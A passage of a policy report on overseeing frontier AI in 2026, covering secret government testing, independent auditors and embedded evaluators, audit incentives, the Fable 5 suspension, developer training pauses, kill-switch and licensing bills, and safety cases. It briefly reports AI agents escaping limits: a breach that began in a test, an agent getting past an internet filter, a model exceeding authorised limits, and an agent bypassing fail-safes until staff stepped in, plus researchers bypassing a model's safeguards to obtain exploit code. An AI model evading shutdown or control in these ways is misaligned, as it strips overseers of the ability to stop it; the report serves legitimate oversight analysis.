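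### Secrecy and publication

The security case for keeping test questions secret is strong, because published questions could help attackers or let developers train their models for the test. Developers also have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets when they hand over an unreleased product.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has urged the White House to release the framework. Tim Harper, who works there, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Security is a weak reason to withhold the framework, since it is unclassified and three companies have seen a draft. Their competitors may not have seen it, and without a public text they have to guess at rules that the largest developers had a chance to comment on.

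The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA director controls both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Making the framework public would not solve this problem. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards in secret, with cleared agencies still making the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

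Extra assessors would take time and money. The federation considers this manageable because these centres already have secure facilities, specialist staff and contracts with the Defense Department. The centres would be independent of the developers, which matters, but their independence from the NSA, whose work they would be checking, is less clear because the NSA is part of the same department.

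Publishing the criteria for trusted partners is easier to defend. Officials can explain what qualifies a hospital or a bank for early access to a powerful model without revealing how to attack one. Early access is also commercially valuable, so a company that doesn't get it should be able to find out why.

British practice is probably the best evidence against the broader argument for secrecy. UK AISI publishes success rates for named models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic continued to give it access afterwards. The American benchmark may rely on intelligence that can't be discussed publicly, so American officials may have to publish less than the British do. They could still disclose that a review took place, how long it lasted and whether the developer fixed the problems reviewers found.

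### How to tell a real review from a formality

A real review usually leaves evidence that outsiders can check, and specific changes are among the best. When a system card describes a vulnerability and credits the institute that found it, the developer is admitting a fault it has little reason to invent. Altman's statement that OpenAI made many changes to GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence because nobody outside can check it. Praise for the reviewers is weaker still, because a developer would be just as pleased with officials who found nothing.

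Outsiders should also look for the conditions of the test. SecureBio disclosed how many days of access it was promised, how many it got, and that it had scaled back its assessment, so readers can judge how much weight its findings deserve. If an institute announces only that it has "evaluated" a model, readers can't tell whether it had a month with the safeguards off or an afternoon with the public version.

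A delayed launch shows that officials had influence over the developer, but they may have used it for reasons unrelated to any test. A launch date that never moves is easier to interpret. If a developer announces the date before testing begins and keeps to it whatever the testers report, the review probably had little effect on the decision to release.

A serious institute that tests several models will also publish findings that developers, or the institute itself, would rather keep quiet. UK AISI has done both, with its Astra results and its account of the July incident. The main public evidence about Washington's review of Astra is that OpenAI took part and liked the process. The White House could also publish how many days the review took, what kind of access the testers had and how many faults OpenAI fixed, without declassifying any test questions.

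## Using independent auditors and evaluators

CAISI and UK AISI have too few staff to examine every frontier model at length, and neither is responsible for checking whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Private organisations can help with both tasks, which require different skills. Independent evaluators test what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Independent auditors check whether the company ran the tests it promised, who saw the results and whether anyone acted on them.

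An audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, while an evaluation tests the model itself. If a developer skipped a biological risk test that its framework requires before staff use a new model, it would fail an audit even if the model was harmless and would pass an evaluation. A company can also follow every step of a weak framework and still release a dangerous model. The White House Accord blurs the distinction by asking each company for an external "auditor or evaluator". Developers have more experience with evaluations. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), for instance, gives advice on testing capabilities and safeguards.

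### How an audit runs

An audit starts with its scope, meaning the claims the auditor will check. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out four claims that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed in November 2026 to check at OpenAI. They are that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developer, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are worth auditing because each could turn out to be false, whereas nobody could test a claim that OpenAI "manages risk responsibly".

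The auditor then needs access to models, records and people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal associated with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, links how confident readers can be in an audit's result to how much access the auditor gets. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table compares the two lowest.

| | AAL-1, limited assurance | AAL-2, moderate assurance |
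|---|---|---|
| Duration | Typically a few weeks | Months at least |
| Subject | One AI system | One or more systems, and the company's wider practices |
| Access to models | Several versions and settings, through the interface that outside programmers use | Partial view of the models' internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, power to remove safeguards |
| Access to the company | Limited non-public information on the system and decisions about it | Safety documents, records of decisions, past incidents, interviews with staff in several departments |

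The highest level of auditing is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditor. An auditor who has only a few weeks and the same access as an outside programmer can't know whether managers ignored a warning, and shouldn't offer an opinion on it.

Auditors also have to decide how much weight each piece of evidence deserves. METR spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. It used test results and computing data to estimate that Anthropic was improving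 its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Access to data on Anthropic's unreleased models led METR to a higher estimate than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published.

Auditors should state their opinion plainly in their reports, including any reservations. Accountants call an opinion with reservations "qualified". METR (2026) gave something close to a qualified opinion in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion, and found significant problems with the report's analytical rigour.

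In the follow-up, someone checks whether the company has fixed the problems the auditor found. METR reviewed the same subject again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). This time it agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A returning reviewer can tell whether a company has improved its reasoning or only reworded it. But METR can't make Anthropic change anything, and under the Accord a committee of the company's own board has that job.

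Independent evaluators have few common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions and calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio was following AEF-1 when it disclosed how little time it had with GPT-6 Astra. But the standard can't make developers allow more time. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The forum's chair also works for Transluce, which OpenAI has since chosen as an assessor. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations worldwide, but it's a reason for governments to help write the standards.

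### The laws in Illinois and California

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 under Senate Bill 315. Yearly audits are better suited to studying a company than a model, because at the 2026 pace of releases a developer could release and replace a model between two audits. The Illinois auditors will therefore do the most good if they examine how a developer decides to release its models and whether it follows its framework each time. Annual audits cannot replace testing before each release.

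California has begun by organising the supply of auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in 2026 and ordered state agencies to put them into effect quickly, according to Random Lengths News:

- **Senate Bill 813** sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI models and systems for safety and risk.
- **Assembly Bill 1405** creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

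Unlike the Illinois law, neither measure requires developers to be audited. On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations that would fill this gap. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. California would then have an audit requirement for developers, a standard to audit against and a list of qualified auditors. Illinois will need all three by 2028, because an annual audit by an unqualified firm against a company's own vague promises would not satisfy anyone outside the company.

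A registry can exclude people who lack qualifications or hide their interests, but a registered auditor still wants to be hired again.

### Regulatory markets

SB 813 draws on an idea developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments can't keep up with AI through ordinary rule-making, and that companies left to themselves will not protect the public. Hadfield was also among the experts who advised Newsom on the November recommendations.

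In one proposed scheme, a legislature decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents. A public agency then licenses private regulators that show they can achieve those outcomes. AI companies must buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator of their choice. The private regulators write detailed rules, monitor their clients and compete on price and quality. The agency watches the results and takes away the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the required outcomes.

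Private regulators would have a commercial reason to invent better ways of supervising AI. They could also pay higher salaries than a government can and replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislature. A developer could move to a regulator that achieved the same level of safety with less delay.

A developer could also switch to a more lenient private regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the public agency to prevent this by judging regulators on outcomes, but the outcomes that matter most in frontier AI are rare. Suppose two regulators have three clients each, and the chance of a catastrophic accident in a year is 1% for each of the strict regulator's clients and 5% for each of the lax one's. The chance of getting through three years without a catastrophe is then 91% for the strict regulator (0.99⁹) and 63% for the lax one (0.95⁹), so the agency would probably see no catastrophes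 under either. It would have to judge the regulators by smaller failures, such as unauthorised access to outside systems, and by inspecting their work. To do this, it would need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

The quality of certifiers matters more when certification gives developers legal protection. SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, offered developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily. It would also have made a certificate from a lax certifier very valuable, while making it harder for people injured by the model to win compensation. A safe harbour of this kind makes sense only after the state has shown that it can detect and remove poor certifiers.

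### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training and see how staff make decisions, instead of receiving the finished model shortly before launch.

Anthropic's first partner, announced on 18 September, was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic added METR on 15 October and described three tiers of access. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine.

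| Evaluator | What it does or can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six staff with company laptops, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
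| Faculty, at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and tests of whether models behave as intended | More limited rights than METR's |
| Apollo, at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and flagged behaviour | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| METR, at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Reports, under OpenAI's publication protocol |
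| Transluce, at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Reports, under OpenAI's publication protocol |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its discoveries, though OpenAI's researchers are its main audience |

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics say OpenAI has delivered much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages on Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't already approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects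 to deepen these relationships.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. This is a useful protection against rumour, but an employee who reports a problem without a document to prove it depends on the company's agreement to be heard. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without legal compulsion, but concluded, rightly, it seems, that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes considerably closer to that pledge, and it encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

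Employees must also feel safe talking to evaluators. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever access their contracts allow.

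The companies and the evaluators argued longest about publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Within days Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators, though it kept the right to approve reports by firms it had not worked with before. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. The companies reasonably fear that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

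A developer can redact much of the evidence even when the evaluator controls the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how AI was speeding up the company's research, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He added that the study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

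McCandlish may be right about the danger, and METR could still publish a conclusion that was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace. But the public has to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence. A government official with the right to read the unredacted version could check that interpretation without revealing anything to competitors, and neither company's programme is a substitute for that.

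### Resident inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful mostly for showing what the arrangement lacks. In the United States, the examiners inside large national banks work for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency. The bank can't choose them, shorten their stay or withhold a record because it is embarrassing. Their findings are mostly confidential, but they go to an agency that can order the bank to change.

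The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. They walk through the plant, watch tests and read maintenance records, and the commission publishes their inspection reports. If the inspectors find a serious enough problem, the commission can shut the reactor down. It moves inspectors to new sites after some years so that they don't grow too attached to the people they oversee.

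METR works at Anthropic's invitation and reports to both the company and the public. Its team is also very small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people can do good work on a few well-chosen claims.

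Stationing inspectors permanently on site has not always prevented serious failures in nuclear power and banking. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors were on site. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades made in London, although dozens of examiners worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had given its regulator incomplete and misleading information. Inspectors can only follow up on what they notice or are told, so AI developers would still need to report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

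*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a congressional paper from November 2026, proposes placing examiners inside AI companies. If those examiners worked for the government, they would have a legal footing that METR, a private evaluator, lacks. The government would also need people with METR's skills, so it could hire private evaluators as contractors, who would then answer to a public agency instead of the company under review.

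### When the company chooses and pays

Financial independence is hard to define. More than 100 researchers signed a public letter on 18 September saying that evaluators should not belong to frontier developers, have other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on the findings, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture the same day. Accenture does not seem to meet the second condition, because it already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic to design AI products for Accenture's clients. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation directly, though it says the money should eventually come from a common pool or from government.

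METR takes no payment from AI companies or their executives, but it has disclosed that it depends on the companies for access to unreleased models and for free computing, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An evaluator without such ties might be more independent but know much less.

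The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from pollution control. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many factories to have certified outside auditors measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to run a two-year randomised experiment on 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

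The 240 plants in the control group carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes at once. They randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then remeasured a random sample of the same chimneys to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported only 7% of plants as over the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the repeat measurements showed that 59% were. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as complying when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and were more honest under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the individuals.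 Plants with the new audits cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall on average that came mostly from the worst polluters.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it doesn't show which of them is essential. The central pool is the easiest to copy. Illinois or the federal government could charge every covered developer a levy and have a public body pay the auditors, so that no company could punish an honest report by withholding a fee. American bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work for agencies that the industries they supervise largely fund through compulsory charges.

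Assigning auditors at random would be harder in frontier AI, which has perhaps ten developers and very few organisations able to audit them, than in Gujarat, where hundreds of plants needed broadly similar measurements. SecureBio specialises in biology and Goodfire in the internal workings of models, so random assignment would waste their expertise. A public body could instead choose the auditor from a short list of qualified firms, after checking for conflicts of interest. Most importantly, the company would no longer control the choice.

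The repeat measurements matter a great deal and would be the hardest part to reproduce in AI auditing. A second engineer can check an emissions reading by measuring the chimney again, but two competent auditors can disagree in good faith about whether a developer's safety case is convincing. A regulator could still have a second team rerun some of the model tests, reread a sample of internal records, or ask the company to plant a known fault to see whether the auditor finds it. If six developers were each audited once a year, checking a fifth of the audits would mean about one check a year. At that rate, it would take many years to gather enough results to tell which auditors were reliable, so each check would have to be thorough.

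Because the market is small, auditors and evaluators would still depend on developers' cooperation even with a central pool. An auditor with five equal clients loses 20% of its work if one of them refuses to cooperate again, and an evaluator that lives on grants can lose the access it needs for its research. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A legal right of access would protect them better than a new source of money.

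### What a bad audit looks like

A long run of unqualified reports should make regulators suspicious. Stelling and colleagues gave safety frameworks low scores in 2025, so it would be surprising if every auditor soon found nothing wrong. The auditors might be too lenient, or the companies might have written frameworks that are very easy to follow. A regulator can tell these explanations apart by reading the framework alongside the audit.

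An audit's narrow scope can be hard to spot, because everything in the report may be true. Avani Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI audits, warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that customers can mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. She also points out that an auditor may have helped design the controls it is judging. A regulator should ask for a list of what the auditor wanted to examine but didn't, with the reason for each omission. Apollo has promised that its reports on OpenAI will include the questions it couldn't assess, which would be good practice for every auditor.

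Suppressed findings may leave little trace, especially if evaluators soften them before the company asks. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI first planned to give them two days, but they ended up with six. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. Reuters reported that the investigators changed the emphasis and tone of their report after hearing from OpenAI, and that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced their decisions. They stood by their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, also disclosed that METR had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on safety. Buyers and regulators would find those comparisons very useful.

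METR deserves credit for admitting these compromises, which a less scrupulous evaluator would have kept quiet about, but regulators shouldn't have to depend on such candour. A law could give them the auditor's draft as well as the final report, so they could see what the company had persuaded the auditor to change. Regulators should also know when a company drops its auditor. Listed American companies must announce such a change within days and disclose any recent disagreements with the departing firm, and frontier developers could easily do the same.

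## Deciding who can delay or stop a model

An auditor or testing institute can find a serious fault in a model, but someone else must decide whether to release it. In the United States, the developer usually makes that decision. Several bills in Congress would let officials suspend a dangerous model, but none had become law by late November 2026, as Tam noted. In June 2026, the federal government forced a model offline using powers designed to control exports.

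### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order didn't cover Americans, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

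The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all eight could produce the same exploit. The bypass therefore seems to have given attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere, though this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted to make the model available again.

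The administration presented the order as a temporary safety measure. InfoQ (2026) reported that David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release. On 26 June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable's users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

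Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. His letter lifting the controls also said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future model releases, Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’* reported. The Commerce Department had in effect approved a frontier model, though no statute set a standard for that decision.

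### When developers hold back on their own

Anthropic had already restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, without being ordered to. It initially judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected partners, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model available to the public.

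Developers have also interrupted training. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI's wider pause in September came after an agent got past an internet filter during training. That month OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. On 30 November Dario Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next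 model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

These cases show that a developer can stop a large training programme at short notice and stay in business, which weakens the claim that any compulsory pause would be ruinous. But several of the pauses came only after a model had entered somebody else's systems or tried to. The companies also chose when to resume, and no law required any outsider to agree that the problem was fixed.

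### From advice to a licence

An agency has the least power when it can only advise. UK AISI and CAISI can tell a developer that a model is dangerous, but the developer may release it anyway. Making the tests compulsory doesn't change much if the tester still can't block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal for compulsory tests without the power to block a release. Like the American AI Security Act, the proposal would also let developers go ahead if the government missed a deadline.

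Staged release gives officials some influence over who gets a model first. Executive Order 14409, which is in force, provides for voluntary staged release and rules out compulsory licensing. Staged release lets hospitals and banks repair their systems before criminals can use the model. It does little about a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it, or one that escapes the company's control before anyone outside has access.

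Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, Commerce could not act alone, and all other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model.

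The judge could act before a disaster, because the thresholds describe possible harm. But it would be hard to show that harm is "imminent" when a model steadily makes attacks easier. If the draft had been law in June, Commerce would probably have struggled to meet that test with Amazon's findings, so Anthropic is proposing a rule that would probably have protected it from the order it had just received. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

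The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let an agency act before going to court. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on a new finding. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of $10 million per violation per day.

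The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials could order a developer to limit access to a model or reduce its computing power before demanding a full shutdown. Possible triggers include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down. However, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began in such a test. Congress should remove that exclusion because several of the worst incidents of 2026 began in tests.

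California's recommendations, which Governor Newsom released on 18 November, would create a similar power at state level. Officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and withdraw the order once the danger passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations bind no one until the legislature acts. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that required a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

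The state would also make developers prove that they can shut their models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This matters because a shutdown order does little if the developer can't carry it out. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reported that one OpenAI agent bypassed several fail-safes and kept running until staff intervened manually.

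The SAFE AI Act comes close to requiring approval before release. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, and by 4 December it had become a discussion draft, not yet introduced as a bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the MONITOR Act, goes further and would require approval for each advanced model before release.

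China already has a law of this kind. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. An accompanying standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers to be acceptable. Regulators had registered more than 300 services by the end of 2024, so requiring approval before release doesn't necessarily mean few releases. But the assessment gives great weight to political content. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a breakout during internal testing would happen before the law required an assessment.

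A licence to operate lets the government decide whether a company may be in the business at all. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework with no bill text yet, borrows from the licensing of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would still need federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could trigger a shutdown directly. A licence gives the government leverage over a company's whole conduct, including its security and management. Making Congress grant each large company's charter is the weakest part of the plan, because lobbying would then decide a question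 of safety.

Some proposals would limit development as well as release, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps design a more capable successor. California's recommendations would let the state cap the practice and make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities. Amodei has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build the next one. A waiting period is the easiest of these to enforce because it doesn't require agreement on how to measure capability growth, though someone would still have to check how the company uses its computers during the wait.

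### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the party with the burden of proof loses. Evidence about frontier models is often inconclusive, so who bears the burden may decide more cases than how the harm threshold is worded. It also matters whether the model stays in use during the dispute.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Who must prove what | The model in the meantime |
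|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Commerce must persuade a judge of imminent catastrophic risk | Stays in use |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill | Commerce must justify its order at a hearing | Suspended |
| California's recommendations | Advice to legislators | The state needs compelling evidence; the developer can challenge the order in court | Halted unless a court intervenes |
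| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The developer must meet federal standards; Commerce decides whether to block | Under test before use |
| China's measures | Law | The provider must complete an assessment and a filing | Not open to the public |
| Charter framework | Framework | The developer must demonstrate safety | Unreleased |

There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the developer before release and on the government afterwards. Before release, the developer holds nearly all the evidence, and few people depend on the model. Once millions of customers use it, a mistaken order to stop it does much more damage, and officials can cite what the model has done.

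Developers can meet their burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring one before large training runs continue. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "continuing this run will not let the model reach outside systems". The developer divides it into smaller claims that a reviewer can attack:

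- The model can't break out of its training environment, as shown by tests in which experts tried to help it escape.
- If it did break out, monitoring would alert staff within minutes, as shown by drills with planted escapes.
- Staff could then stop every copy, as shown by shutdown tests under realistic conditions.

The reviewer can use the argument to see which evidence matters. The OpenAI agent that evaded its fail-safes would be direct evidence against the last claim, and training should then stop until the developer repairs the shutdown system. OpenAI's timing for the review also makes sense, because a review just before release would have come too late for the escapes of 2026.

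Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. But writing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14, and the official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. Its writers had assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades must be safe. A developer could easily assume that a model is safe because its predecessor caused no disaster, so the reviewer needs the skill and authority to reject a bad safety case.

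### When a delay is worth its cost

The FRONTIER Act would have evaluators judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgment requires at least a rough calculation. Suppose that delaying a model for a review costs $500 million, that the model could cause $50 billion of harm, and that the review would prevent that harm half the time. If *p* is the chance of harm without a review, the review saves *p* × 0.5 × $50 billion on average. That exceeds $500 million when *p* is above 2%.

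These figures are invented, and changing one at a time moves the answer a long way.

| Change | Delay pays once the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| The delay costs $2 billion | 8% |
| The harm would be $5 billion | 20% |
| The harm would be $500 billion | 0.2% |
| The review prevents the harm one time in ten | 10% |
| The review prevents the harm nine times in ten | 1.1% |

Smaller disagreements also compound. An official who expects a delay to cost $1 billion, the harm to cost $20 billion and a review to work a quarter of the time would delay the model only if the chance of harm was at least 20%. A colleague who puts the figures at $250 million, $100 billion and three-quarters would delay it at 0.33%. Their thresholds differ by a factor of 60, though neither official's assumptions are absurd.

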